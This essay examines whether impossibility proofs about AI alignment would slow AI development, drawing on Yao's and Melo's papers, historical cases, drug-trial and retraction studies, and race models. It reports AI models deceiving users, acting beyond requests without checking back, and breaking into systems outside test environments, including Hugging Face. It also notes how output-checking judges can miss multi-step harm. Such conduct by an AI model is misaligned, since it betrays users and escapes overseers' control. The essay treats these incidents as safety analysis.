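*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) presents five "pillars of impossibility". Their main assumption is that a system counts as safe only if someone has proved that no input can make it cause a catastrophe.

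Yao argues that safe settings of a neural network's weights take up no volume among the possible settings, so training will almost never find one. The proof sketch assumes that a tiny change in the weights can always make a safe network unsafe. But a network that is safe by a clear margin on all inputs up to some size stays safe under small enough changes, so such networks take up some volume if they exist. Yao's own experiment also fits poorly with the claim. Of 50,000 very simple systems with random settings, 186 (0.372%) met a safety threshold of 1%, whereas a random search should never find anything in a set with no volume.

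**Checking takes too long.** This is the most solid of the five. A single harmful combination of inputs makes a system unsafe, so proving it safe may require checking every combination. A system with 300 yes-or-no inputs has 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Yao shows that any logical formula can be turned into a system that is safe exactly when the formula is always true. Computer scientists believe that no fast method can check this for every formula.

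Engineers routinely handle problems that are this hard in the worst case, because typical cases are often much easier. Yao replies that a powerful AI would search for the worst case. That is a good reason to worry about the worst input to a given system, but the theorem is about the worst system, one built to be as hard as possible to check. Developers could choose to build systems that are easier to check. They don't at present, and nobody can verify a large language model in this way, so Yao's description of current practice is more convincing than the claim of impossibility.

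There is too little data on rare disasters, since training a model to learn about one that happens once in a million cases takes roughly a million real cases. The reasoning resembles the calculation for testing aircraft software, but developers can also create artificial examples of rare events, as Waymo did with reconstructed crashes.

Yao argues that a network would have to store more independent safety rules than it has room for, but doesn't measure either quantity. A related calculation, which assumes that exactly one possible behaviour is safe, puts the share of safe systems at one in 65,536 for systems with four yes-or-no inputs.

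Yao argues that training for ability reduces safety, because ability comes from learning broad patterns while safety depends on sharp exceptions. Such training may sometimes reduce safety, but the argument doesn't show that it must.

Yao expects society to demand that very powerful AI fail less than once in a billion decisions. At that rate, a system making 1,000 decisions a second would still fail about every 11.6 days. That would be unacceptable if every failure were a catastrophe, but designers can also limit the harm from each failure.

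The paper ends with three options: limit AI to what people can verify, accept a risk that nobody can rule out, or invent systems that are safe by construction. Yao writes there that the barriers are "not a declaration of impossibility", which is hard to reconcile with the abstract's claim that alignment rests on a "fundamental logical contradiction".

### Building AI that people can check

Other researchers have tried to develop safety by construction. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that no program can check every AI for alignment. But they argue that developers don't have to start with an arbitrary AI and can instead build one from parts with proven properties, combined only in ways that preserve those properties.

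The property they care about most is that the system always stops. An ordinary neural network does, because it performs a fixed number of calculations for each input. If its inputs also have a fixed length of L bits, somebody could in principle check all 2ᴸ of them. The halting problem is therefore not an obstacle, but checking every input is infeasible in practice. At eight bits per character, there are 2⁸⁰⁰ possible inputs of only 100 characters, which is more than 10²⁴⁰.

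Melo and colleagues therefore suggest a filter. A separate program, the judge, checks each output before it leaves the system and replaces any it rejects with a harmless one, so the combined system's outputs always pass the judge's check. But they admit that the main difficulty is writing a judge that recognises harm correctly. Developers already use filters that learn from examples to recognise harmful text, but these come with no guarantee. A judge that checks one output at a time could also miss harm that results from many innocent-looking steps.

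AI agents create another problem. An agent runs a model over and over, so it may never stop even if each run does. The simplest remedy is a counter that ends the process after a fixed number of steps. Melo and colleagues also propose giving the agent a goal that loses value over time, such as

U = R − αeᵝᵗ,

where R is the reward for the task, t is the time spent, and α and β are positive constants. The penalty eventually outweighs any limited reward, so stopping becomes the best choice. Unlike the counter, however, this works only if the agent really pursues the goal its developers wrote down, which is a large part of the alignment problem.

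They say clearly that a system people can check is not necessarily aligned. Their paper is a good answer to the halting argument, because it shows that the theorem doesn't rule out verifiable AI. But the paper doesn't show that anyone can make such an AI as capable as the models companies sell, and companies have an obvious reason to reject a much weaker product.

### Spending after the impossibility papers

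AI spending has grown greatly since these papers first appeared. Arvan's article mentioned that AI research and development was expected to cost more than $250 billion in 2025. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta alone spent about $410 billion on data centres and other capital projects that year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. The plans for 2026 that Fortune reported that October, in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*, add up to as much as $740 billion, 80% more. Not all of this money is for AI, but AI is the main reason for the increase.

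If the papers slowed this spending, the effect was too small to stand out. That is only weak evidence about what would happen after a result that experts accepted. Experts can accept the halting proof and still have good reasons to deny that it shows alignment is impossible, so investors who ignored these papers were not ignoring an expert consensus. Papers of this kind were still appearing in November 2026, when *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* came out.

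Developers also had little to give up, because most of the proofs rule out a guarantee that an AI will never cause harm, and the leading companies sell their models without one. The theorems about fairness and false statements are better evidence of how people respond to a result they accept. In those cases, people revised their goal and continued the work, although the harms at stake were much smaller than those people fear from superintelligence.

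### OpenAI and the model it did not release

Test results and security incidents had a more visible effect on OpenAI in 2026. After its models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused training new models for two weeks, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI had learned of the break-in a week after it happened. It used the pause to monitor its agents more closely and isolate its test environments better.

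In August OpenAI slowed the release of its next model, GPT-6 Astra, because it "cannot rule out" that the model had critical hacking abilities, it told Axios (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI had no proof that Astra was dangerous, but it couldn't yet show that the model was below a danger threshold. It expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. The delay lasted weeks, and Astra was out by 3 September (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). OpenAI also described a new alignment test that a model has to pass before its own staff can use it.

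On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking back with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to Gangwar (2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*), the company had expected the model to be much better at handling tasks without human help.

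These findings were in one sense much weaker than an impossibility theorem, since they concerned a single model and left open whether the next one would be better. That probably made them easier to act on. Jain could name the model and describe what it had done wrong, and the company could try to fix it. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so the company had both safety and commercial reasons to act. OpenAI could also absorb the setback, because it had released GPT-6 Astra and two other GPT-6 models that same month.

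In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credited OpenAI for the decision but argued that a private company should not be the one to make it. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so its customers waited perhaps a month longer than planned for an improved Astra.

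## What separated the results that slowed work from those that did not

The table compares the cases. "Open problem" means nobody had solved the problem or proved it unsolvable. "None visible" means spending, staffing and deployment did not noticeably fall.

| Case | What the result ruled out | Kind of result | Who held the money or the permit | Workaround | Effect on the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
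| Perceptrons, 1969 | Capability | Theorem | A few US agencies | Training multilayer networks, after 17 years | Some slowing; money went to symbolic AI |
| Machine translation, 1960 and 1966 | Capability | Finding | Three US agencies | Rougher or narrower uses, from 1970 | No general fall after 1960; a decade of scarce money after 1966 |
| Quantum bit commitment, 1997 | Safeguard | Theorem | Research funders | Extra physical assumptions, from 1999 | Research changed direction |
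| Perfect program obfuscation, 2001 | Safeguard | Theorem | Research funders, software companies | A weaker goal, after 12 years | A quiet decade in theory; products unaffected |
| Police access to encryption, 1997 | Safeguard | Finding | Governments, technology companies | Limited designs only, from 2018 | Companies built little access; governments still want it |
| Defence against ICBMs, 1968 | Capability | Finding | President and Congress | None | With a treaty, no deployment from the mid-1970s to 2004 |
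| Software for "Star Wars", 1985 | Verification | Finding | President and Congress | A smaller goal, from the late 1990s | Less growth than planned, but still billions a year |
| Boost-phase defence, 2003 | Capability | Finding | President and Congress | None at the time | Main projects cancelled after six to eight years |
| Ignition of the atmosphere, 1942–46 | A danger | Finding | US government | Not needed | None visible |
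| First hydrogen bomb design, 1950 | Capability | Finding | US government | Compressing the fuel, after about a year | Design dropped, programme continued |
| Nuclear waste in California, 1976 | Safeguard | Open problem | State Energy Commission | None | One project stopped, no new plants since |
| Nuclear waste in Sweden, 1977 | Safeguard | Open problem | Government | A looser reading of the law, within two years | At most three years' delay |
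| Airliner software, 1993 | Verification | Finding | Aviation regulators | Rules on how companies write software, already in use | None visible |
| Driverless cars, 2016 | Verification | Finding | Car companies, some regulators | Gradual release, from 2020 | None visible |
| Fair risk scores, 2017 | Safeguard | Theorem | Courts | Choosing one kind of fairness, at once | None visible |
| False statements by language models, 2023 | Safeguard | Theorem | AI companies | Letting models decline to answer, by 2025 | None visible |
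| Control of superintelligence, from 2016 | Safeguard and verification | Theorems of disputed relevance | AI companies and investors | Approximate or restricted methods, so far only proposed | None visible |

By a generous count, some of the work shrank, stopped or never got far in seven of the 17 rows, though other causes contributed every time. The seven are perceptrons, machine translation, the theory of obfuscation, police access, missile defence after 1968, boost-phase defence and nuclear power in California.

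### Five explanations

Work slowed most often after results that ruled out a capability. It shrank in four of the five rows of this kind, but in only three of the other twelve. The fifth row, on the first hydrogen bomb design, also fits in a narrow sense, since nobody built that design. Police access to encryption is an exception to the pattern. The result ruled out only the safeguard, not the access itself, yet companies built little access, largely because they and their customers didn't want it. Even a result that rules out a capability tends to end one way of achieving it rather than the whole effort. Los Alamos had a better bomb design within about a year, and the US government is again paying for a nationwide missile shield.

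Having a single funder or regulator should make it easier to act on bad news, but a single decision-maker can also insist on going ahead. Machine translation fits the first pattern well, because one committee advised all three funding agencies. The hydrogen bomb fits the second, because the US government controlled all American work on it and continued even when calculations suggested that the only available design would not work.

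Machine translation also fits the idea that people give up more easily when they have a cheaper alternative. But human translators were presumably good value in 1960 too, so the alternative seems to have mattered only after somebody compared the prices. Obfuscation is an exception. Theorists did little work on it for a decade, even though software companies had no substitute for it.

The hydrogen bomb provides the best evidence that rivalry affects whether these results slow work. The same flawed design was a low priority in 1944 but an urgent one in 1950, after the first Soviet atomic test. This is about as close to a controlled comparison as the history offers, although the Second World War had also ended by then. Missile defence in 1972 is an exception, because the United States and the Soviet Union were racing and still agreed to limit their defences.

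The idea that work slows when no workaround is in sight is harder to test, because everyone now knows which workarounds succeeded. *Perceptrons* fits the idea, since several groups had looked for a way to train multilayer networks and failed. Parnas's finding about missile defence software is a counterexample, because Congress kept paying for the programme even though nobody had a way to test such software realistically. Obfuscation is somewhere in between, because researchers had a weaker goal from the start but no way to achieve it.

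My best guess is that the common factor was how much whoever could stop the work stood to lose by stopping it.

In the cases where work slowed, the people who could stop it had little to lose by stopping, or got something in return. Officials didn't need the machine translation they gave up. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union each limited their missile defences in exchange for limits on the other's. California's utilities had mostly lost interest in new reactors, and technology companies preferred not to build police access into their products. By contrast, the US government feared a Soviet hydrogen bomb and thought it had a great deal to lose by not building its own.

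This explanation comes from the same cases it is supposed to explain, so the good fit is weak evidence. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, but the table has only 17 rows, several of them about the same programme, so many other explanations would fit about as well.

### Did a proof add anything?

Work shrank in two of the six rows with theorems and in four of the nine with unproven findings. The comparison isn't quite fair, because most of the theorems concern safeguards, but nothing here suggests that proofs slowed work more often than unproven findings did.

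Nancy Lynch, a computer scientist at MIT, offered a likely reason in *A Hundred Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Computing*, a 1989 talk about systems made of many communicating computers. She suggested that most developers probably keep trying even after someone proves their goal impossible. She didn't consider this obstinate, because their goals are usually flexible. If they can't build a system that always works, they may settle for one that nearly always does.

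Proofs have sometimes stopped theoretical work, and in physics they stopped too much of it. *No-Go Theorems: What Are They Good For?* (Dardashti, 2021) describes physicists' attempts in the 1960s to unite the symmetries of space and time with the symmetries of properties such as a particle's charge. In 1967 Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved that, under five stated assumptions, the two kinds of symmetry could only exist side by side without mixing. Most physicists then dropped the subject.

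Between 1971 and 1974, three groups with other aims mixed the symmetries anyway, using a more general kind of algebra than the theorem had assumed. Physicists now call the result supersymmetry. Mathematicians had introduced this algebra in the mid-1950s, so the workaround predated the theorem. But the theorem's five stated assumptions did not include the restriction to ordinary algebra, and none of the groups' original papers mentioned the theorem.

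John von Neumann's 1932 proof about quantum mechanics had a similar history. It was supposed to rule out any deeper theory that would complete quantum mechanics with "hidden variables". Grete Hermann objected in 1935 that one of its assumptions already contained the conclusion. Two physicists who didn't know of her objection still described the proof as "rather decisive" in 1963, three years before John Bell published his own criticism. Dardashti concludes that such theorems are at first "unreliable tools in stopping research programmes". He means that they rarely justify stopping, even though researchers have sometimes stopped because of them.

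A proof can strongly influence theorists, but both physics examples concern ideas with no customers and no military use, and a line of theory is much easier to drop than a weapon or a product. In engineering, a proof has mainly helped to settle arguments about the exact goal it rules out. Cryptographers, for example, no longer look for a perfect obfuscator for all programs. The finding about police access was unproven, so officials could respond by asking for better engineering.

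### How drug companies react to a rival's failure

Statistical studies can supplement the historical cases by showing how people respond to bad technical news across thousands of examples. *Trials and Terminations* (Krieger, 2021) examines whether companies became more likely to abandon a drug project after a competitor abandoned a related one. It covers 10,637 projects that entered phase II trials, usually the first major test of whether a drug works in patients, between 1997 and 2014.

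He sorted the failed projects by disease and by technology, meaning the molecule in the body that the drug acts on and what the drug does to it. He then compared projects in the six months after a competitor's failure with other projects of the same age for the same disease. His model multiplies the normal rate of abandonment by e^β, where β measures the effect of the news:

- If the failed drug had the same technology and was for the same disease, β was 0.739. Since e^0.739 ≈ 2.09, companies were 109% more likely to abandon their own project.
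- If it had the same technology but was for another disease, they were 17% more likely to do so.
- If it was for the same disease but had a different technology, there was no significant change on average.

A company has good reason to reconsider a drug when a competitor's similar drug fails. In 2018, for example, the drug company Incyte announced that a cancer drug designed to block an enzyme called IDO had failed. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of its own IDO drug, citing Incyte's failure. Bristol-Myers ended three trials of an IDO drug it had obtained in a $1.25 billion acquisition.

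But even the most relevant bad news left most projects running. Companies officially ended an average of 1.2% of projects per quarter. If that rate doubled to 2.5%, about 95% would still be running six months later. Including projects that ended without an announcement raises the average to 4% a quarter, but most would still survive the news. Krieger estimates that without this kind of learning there would have been 129 fewer terminations, or about 5%. He puts the money that companies redirected at more than $2 billion.

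Developers with projects in phase III, the last stage before approval, showed no significant reaction when a competitor failed in phase II. Krieger's explanation is that they already had better evidence of their own. When few companies were working on a disease, the failure of a rival using a different technology made the others more likely to continue, presumably because they expected a larger share of the market.

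These results carry over only partly to products that work but are unsafe. Regulators require evidence that a drug is safe as well as beneficial, so a drug that is too dangerous to approve is also a commercial failure. Software companies could sell insecure obfuscators because nobody had to approve them. Krieger's main estimates also combine drugs that were unsafe with drugs that didn't work, so they can't show which kind of failure companies take more seriously.

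A company may also have good reasons to think its own product will escape the problem. Krieger cites a study of AstraZeneca's projects in which about half of the safety failures in clinical trials came from the drug's intended target, which should worry a rival with the same target. The other half came from unintended effects elsewhere in the body, which a slightly different molecule might avoid. An impossibility theorem that covered every possible design would rule out such an escape, but those in the table cover much less.

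### What happens to a field after a retraction

Scientists also receive bad news when a journal retracts a paper. In *Retractions*, Azoulay, Furman and colleagues (2014) examined 1,104 retractions in the life sciences. They used subject keywords to find earlier papers by other people on closely related topics, and compared these with papers printed next to them in the same journals. After a retraction, citations to the retracted paper fell by 69% and citations to the related papers by 5.7%.

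The effect on new work was larger. When a retracted paper's results were clearly unreliable, the number of new papers in the surrounding field fell by about 27% relative to similar fields. Funding from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, fell by about 74%. The funding figure probably exaggerates how much support the NIH itself withdrew. Azoulay and colleagues counted a grant only if it led to a paper in the field within three years, so researchers who took their grants to another topic would also have lowered the total.

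Retractions for fraud reduced citations to related papers by 7.8%, while retractions for honest mistakes caused no decline. The results were equally unusable in both cases, so the reason for the retraction mattered more than one would expect if scientists were only learning that a result was false. Academic authors cited the related papers about 5% less, but authors at companies hardly changed how often they cited them. Both groups avoided the retracted papers themselves to the same extent.

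Azoulay and colleagues suggest that academics feared for their reputations if they stayed in a tainted field, while company scientists cared more about whether the work could still lead to a product. That seems plausible, although fraud may also give people good reason to suspect other papers in the field. If reputation explains much of the decline, a scandal can slow research more than an equally damaging technical finding, especially among people who don't expect to profit from the work. A retraction is much weaker than an impossibility result, because it removes support for a claim without showing that the claim is false, let alone that nobody can reach the goal.

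### Restraint without an impossibility result

People have also held back from valuable technologies even though nobody had shown that they were impossible or could not be made safe. AI Impacts estimates that cooling the planet by geoengineering could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth of that. Climate scientists and activists have largely prevented the research. They argue, among other things, that nobody has shown geoengineering to be safe, but they also oppose the small experiments that could provide evidence. California's waste law had a similar effect, because the utilities could do little to meet its condition themselves.

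A norm like this can be fragile when it depends on a small community. After the editor of a leading climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering in 2006, the number of papers on the subject grew more than twentyfold within two years.

Regulation was more important in the other two cases that AI Impacts studied. Ethics boards have kept trials that deliberately infect volunteers rare, and researchers ran the first one for a COVID-19 vaccine only after regulators had approved several vaccines on other evidence. AI Impacts points out that people blame regulators for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something useful, which gives regulators a reason to be cautious even when the benefits are enormous. In nuclear power, public opposition led to stricter rules and fewer plants, so companies had fewer chances to learn how to build plants cheaply.

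AI Impacts cautions that, in its own cases, the benefits of continuing would have gone mostly to society at large, so it is unclear whether any company or government gave up much for itself by stopping. This fits the pattern in the table, where decision-makers stopped most readily when they had little to lose.

Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by Matthijs Maas, covers many more technologies in less detail. It reports that countries abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had started or considered. It also describes how English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. This mistaken belief delayed a technology for longer than any theorem in the table did. Other projects ended because of treaties, costs or disputes between officials. Maas thinks restraint was easier when a technology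 needed long development with no profitable use along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it.

Maas also warns that when a government gives up a weapon because of its risks, later observers often assume that the weapon would never have worked. This could make infeasibility findings look more influential than they were. The pause in missile defence may well be an example, since people can easily remember the physicists' technical criticism as the reason for a treaty that also served both governments' interests.

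Careful observers classify the same decision differently. Maas lists Brilliant Pebbles, a plan for small interceptors in orbit, among the projects the United States gave up because of risks and treaty commitments. But the Soviet Union had also just collapsed, and the programme was expensive. Maas attributes the long delay in neural networks to early choices that directed money and hardware towards symbolic AI, while Minsky once credited his and Papert's theorems. These explanations may all be partly true, and a table with one cell for each effect can't separate them.

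Another problem is that the table leaves out ideas that engineers quietly dropped after a calculation, so it probably understates how often impossibility results stop work before anyone has spent much money on it. The cases in the table are mostly famous, and AI Impacts found its examples by brainstorming, asking people and searching related writing, which also tends to turn up famous ones.

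## What a demonstrated impossibility of alignment would change

Suppose that researchers proved alignment impossible and other experts accepted the proof. What happened next would depend partly on what they had proved, because people who call alignment impossible can mean at least four things:

- No aligned superintelligence can exist. Every possible design would act against human interests.
- Nobody can build one reliably. Aligned designs are possible, but no method of producing them works dependably.
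- Nobody can verify one. A developer might build an aligned system but could never confirm that it was aligned.
- None stays aligned forever. A system might behave well for years but would eventually go wrong.

A proof that no aligned superintelligence can exist would be the most powerful impossibility result, and is probably the hardest to obtain. A computer that simulated a group of clever, decent people at 10,000 times normal speed might be a counterexample. A reader suggested this in reply to *If we had known the atmosphere would ignite*, an Alignment Forum post whose author hopes for an impossibility proof. The author reasonably doubted that the simulated people would stay decent with so much power, but that doubt is far from a proof that alignment is impossible.

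The claim about verification is closest to the existing theorems, but those rule out only a single checker that works for every program, and a developer needs to verify just one system. To rule that out, someone would have to prove that nobody can verify the alignment of any superintelligence, even one designed to be easy to check. That result would be much stronger than the halting theorem, which still allows programmers to prove that particular programs halt, as they routinely do.

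A proof that no system stays aligned forever might change the least, because it need not show how long alignment lasts. A system with a 1% chance of going wrong each year has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of staying aligned for a century. At 0.001% a year, the system will still go wrong eventually, but its chance of staying aligned for a century is 99.9%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists about AI, makes none of these four claims. He argues in *AGI Ruin* that people are not on course to solve alignment in time, on the first try that matters, though they might well solve it if they had 100 years and unlimited retries. This is an infeasibility finding with a deadline. If he is right, slowing AI down would be more useful than if alignment were permanently impossible, because researchers could use the extra time to solve it.

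The table gives what each result would probably offer three groups of people.

| What someone proves | A regulator | A developer | An investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None can exist | Grounds for a permanent ban on every design | No safe version to aim for, so a reason to stop at weaker systems | A reason to prefer companies that stop there |
| Nobody can build one reliably | Grounds to refuse any method the theorem covers | A reason to try other methods, or to accept the odds | A gamble, which investors are used to |
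| Nobody can verify one | Grounds to refuse permission, if the law makes developers prove safety | A reason to rely on tests and gradual release | Higher insurance and legal costs, if insurers and courts care |
| None stays aligned forever | Grounds for inspections and expiry dates | A maintenance problem | Little, since the profits come first |

A proof about verification would greatly help a regulator whose law already required verification, but would be of little use to other regulators. One reader of the Alignment Forum post similarly argued that anyone who could persuade the world never to launch a superintelligence without a mathematical proof of alignment would already have won most of the political argument, even before showing that no such proof is possible.

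### A $10 million prize

The post proposes an "Impossibility X-Prize" of perhaps $10 million for a proof that alignment is impossible. Its analogy is a hypothetical in which physicists at Los Alamos found, by a calculation clear enough for everyone to see, that the first nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Governments could then have locked up uranium supplies, watched for enrichment plants and punished offenders severely. In that scenario, if the physicists had thought of the question but not done the calculation, the Trinity test would have killed everyone. The prize is meant to produce an equivalent result for AI, "the ignition calculation of our generation".

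The prize is attractive to a sponsor, who pays only if somebody succeeds. The attempt might also produce better definitions or even hints about how to align AI. The author agreed with a reader that a proof that alignment is possible should win the money too. Accepting such a proof would make the contest look less like a campaign, but the winning proof might then encourage developers.

The comparison with the atmosphere has a weakness, however. A bomb that burns the whole atmosphere is useless even to the government that builds it, so that finding would have ruled out the capability as well as the safeguard. A proof that alignment is impossible might rule out only the safeguard. According to the post, people living with an unaligned superintelligence might be lucky and happy, and developers could hope for that outcome. To have the force of the imagined ignition calculation, the proof would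 need a second result showing that an unaligned superintelligence would almost certainly cause a catastrophe. That result would probably be an infeasibility finding, because it depends on how machines and people would behave in practice.

Several readers doubted that a proof would change much. The author had imagined a senator confronting a chief executive with proof that nobody can guarantee human control of AI. One reader thought the executive would probably answer that one of the proof's assumptions doesn't apply to the company's system and another is pure science fiction. The executive might be right. Back-propagation and the compressed hydrogen bomb both worked despite impossibility results, because each result had assumed something that engineers could change. Another reader expected any real proof to cover only certain kinds of AI, which would be like warning people about atomic bombs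 while leaving hydrogen bombs available.

Another objection was that developers who felt 99.9% certain of their system would not wait for mathematical certainty. That would be reasonable for most products. But if the remaining 0.1% is a chance of killing everyone, that is about 8 million expected deaths, and more than 300 times the three-in-a-million limit that Compton supposedly set for the atomic bomb. 99.9% is also a very demanding standard, and no existing method can show that a superintelligence meets it. Developers might well make this argument, but it is a weak reason to go ahead.

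### Arguments about definitions

Developers would find it hard to claim that the proof contained a mistake, because mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language and have a computer check every step, as they did in 2024 for the fifth busy beaver number. This check establishes whether the conclusion follows from the definitions and assumptions. Developers would instead dispute whether the formal definition of "aligned" matches what people care about.

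The discussion under the Alignment Forum post shows how quickly this can happen. One participant offered a minimal definition, under which an AI is aligned if its continued existence never changes the world so much that existing humans could not survive. Another reader soon found problems with it:

- An AI could cause a catastrophe within a year and then cease to exist.
- An AI that made the Earth uninhabitable in a trillion years would count as misaligned, although most people would be delighted with a trillion good years.
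- Humans might change in the meantime and be able to live in the new conditions.

The participant replied that the argument actually concerned extinction within about 500 years. That claim is much more relevant, but it needs a different proof, because a theorem about what happens eventually doesn't establish when it will happen. Each repair to a definition also changes what the proof must show.

People can also accept the proof and its definitions and still draw opposite conclusions. A reader gave an example from economics. Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved that supply and demand can balance for every good at once under very demanding conditions. Some people concluded that competitive equilibrium was a useless guide to policy, because real markets don't meet those conditions. Others took the theorem as support for real markets. An impossibility proof for perfect alignment could similarly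 persuade some people to stop and convince others that imperfect alignment is all anyone can reasonably ask for.

### The danger to safety research

A proof might also lead people to abandon work that makes AI safer. *Perceptrons* is a worrying precedent, since readers extended its theorems about single-layer machines to neural networks in general. Funders who heard that "alignment is impossible" might stop funding research on monitoring AI systems, limiting what they can access, or detecting deception. A theorem showing that perfect alignment is impossible would not rule out any of these methods, and companies would need them even more if they kept building AI.

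*What would we do if alignment were futile?*, a post written before ChatGPT that its author no longer endorses, allows a rough estimate of the loss. It relies on guesses that the world spent $100 million a year on alignment research and that progress grows with the square root of spending. Twenty times as much money would then buy about 4.5 times the progress, so five years of work would achieve what would otherwise take 22. By the same rule, cutting spending by three quarters would halve progress. The author admitted that these numbers are guesses, but they illustrate why it matters whether alignment is shown to be very hard, which is a reason to spend more on it, or impossible, which looks like a reason to spend nothing.

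Some of the effort spent on alignment might move into politics. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that predicting what an AI system will do is a more basic problem than aligning it, and that prediction may be insoluble for systems more intelligent than people. If so, they write, researchers would have to rethink AI safety radically, including its relation to politics. Moving effort into politics would be worthwhile if political action then stopped the development of superintelligence. If it didn't, the same systems would be built with fewer people working on their safety.

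### Two developers in a race

Even developers who believed the proof would have to consider their competitors. As an illustration with invented payoffs, suppose two developers each choose whether to build a superintelligence or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 1. If either builds, a catastrophe occurs with probability p and both get 0. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets 3 and the loser gets 0.5. If both build, each is equally likely to win.

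A developer who builds alone gets an average of 3(1 − p). If both build, each gets

(1 − p) × (3 + 0.5)/2 = 1.75(1 − p).

A developer who holds back while the other builds gets 0.5(1 − p). The table gives one developer's average payoff for three values of p.

| | p = 20% | p = 50% | p = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It builds alone | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Both build | 1.4 | 0.875 | 0.35 |
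| Only the other builds | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.1 |

If the other developer holds back, building is better when 3(1 − p) is more than 1, so when p is below 2/3. Both developers prefer mutual restraint to a race when 1.75(1 − p) is less than 1, so when p is above 3/7, or about 43%. When p is between these two values, each developer wants both to stop but would break an agreement to stop if the other kept it, so they need someone to enforce it.

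Above 2/3, neither has a reason to break a mutual agreement. A convincing proof could help a great deal here, by raising both developers' estimates of p past that point. But both building is also stable, however high p is, as long as it is below 1. If the other developer is going to build anyway, holding back leaves the risk of catastrophe unchanged and gives up the chance of winning. The developers therefore have to trust each other as well as the proof. If q is the chance that the other will build, holding back is better only when

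q < (3p − 2)/(1.75p − 0.75).

When p is 80%, a developer should hold back unless it thinks the other developer is more than about 62% likely to build. When p is 70%, that threshold drops to about 21%, so a much weaker suspicion is enough to restart the race.

Disagreement about p also restarts the race. Suppose one developer accepts the proof and puts p at 80%, while the other rejects an assumption and puts it at 40%. The sceptic does better by building, whether or not the believer builds. The sceptic wouldn't even want a treaty, since by its estimate a race has an expected payoff of 1.05 and mutual restraint only 1. The believer expects the sceptic to build, which leaves it with 0.35 for building and 0.1 for holding back, so it builds too, despite putting the probability of catastrophe at 80%.

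More developers make such a disagreement more likely. If each has an independent 10% chance of remaining unconvinced, the chance that at least one does is 19% with two developers and 65% with ten. The payoffs also count only the developers' own gains and losses. Most of the people a catastrophe would kill have no share in the winnings, so the public might reasonably want both developers to stop at a p well below 43%.

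### An earlier model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a different choice. Every team builds AI, and each chooses its level of safety precautions, s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, its capability minus s, wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

Capability varies randomly between 0 and a number μ. When μ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners. Enmity between the teams, e, ranges from 0 to 1. A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − e if a rival does, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

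Suppose that there are n teams, and that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team lowers s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth se, so the team gains εse/μ. But the team would have won with probability 1/n anyway, and in that case the extra risk costs it ε/n. The teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost, which gives

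s = μ/(en),

or complete safety if this is more than 1. With μ = 2 and e = 1, two teams take every precaution, but five teams choose s = 0.4 and so have a 60% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity between the five lowers this to 20%.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowledge can make the race more dangerous. For two teams with μ = 2 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows either team's capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and about 42% if each knows both. A team that knows it is behind has a reason to take risks, and so does a leader who sees a rival close behind.

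An impossibility proof would supply information about the danger of building rather than the strength of rivals. In the two-developer example, such information helps if both developers believe it. The proof would also remove the most hopeful feature of Armstrong and colleagues' model, that a team can always choose complete safety. If alignment is impossible, friendlier teams could still agree to stop, but they could not make building safe by being more careful.

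### Who could act on a proof?

*What would we do if alignment were futile?* lists people and institutions that might be persuaded to slow down, including OpenAI's leaders, other top researchers and the US government, which could impose export controls without a new act of Congress. One sceptical reader replied that governments rarely restrict a technology because of a careful argument, and would need an event on the scale of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Another said that if any AI would destroy the world, they would want to dismantle supercomputers, close the main chip factories and confiscate games consoles, but saw no way that governments would agree.

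Recent events partly support the readers who expected incidents to matter more than arguments. In September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. The accord calls for controls to keep models from breaking into computer systems in unintended ways. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, this wording came after three of the companies disclosed that their models had got into systems outside their test environments. But those incidents did far less damage than the 2001 attacks and produced only a voluntary agreement.

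Many people already want to put the burden of proof on developers. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, launched its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The statement had more than 71,000 signatures by July 2026. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed it, described it as a demand for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense.

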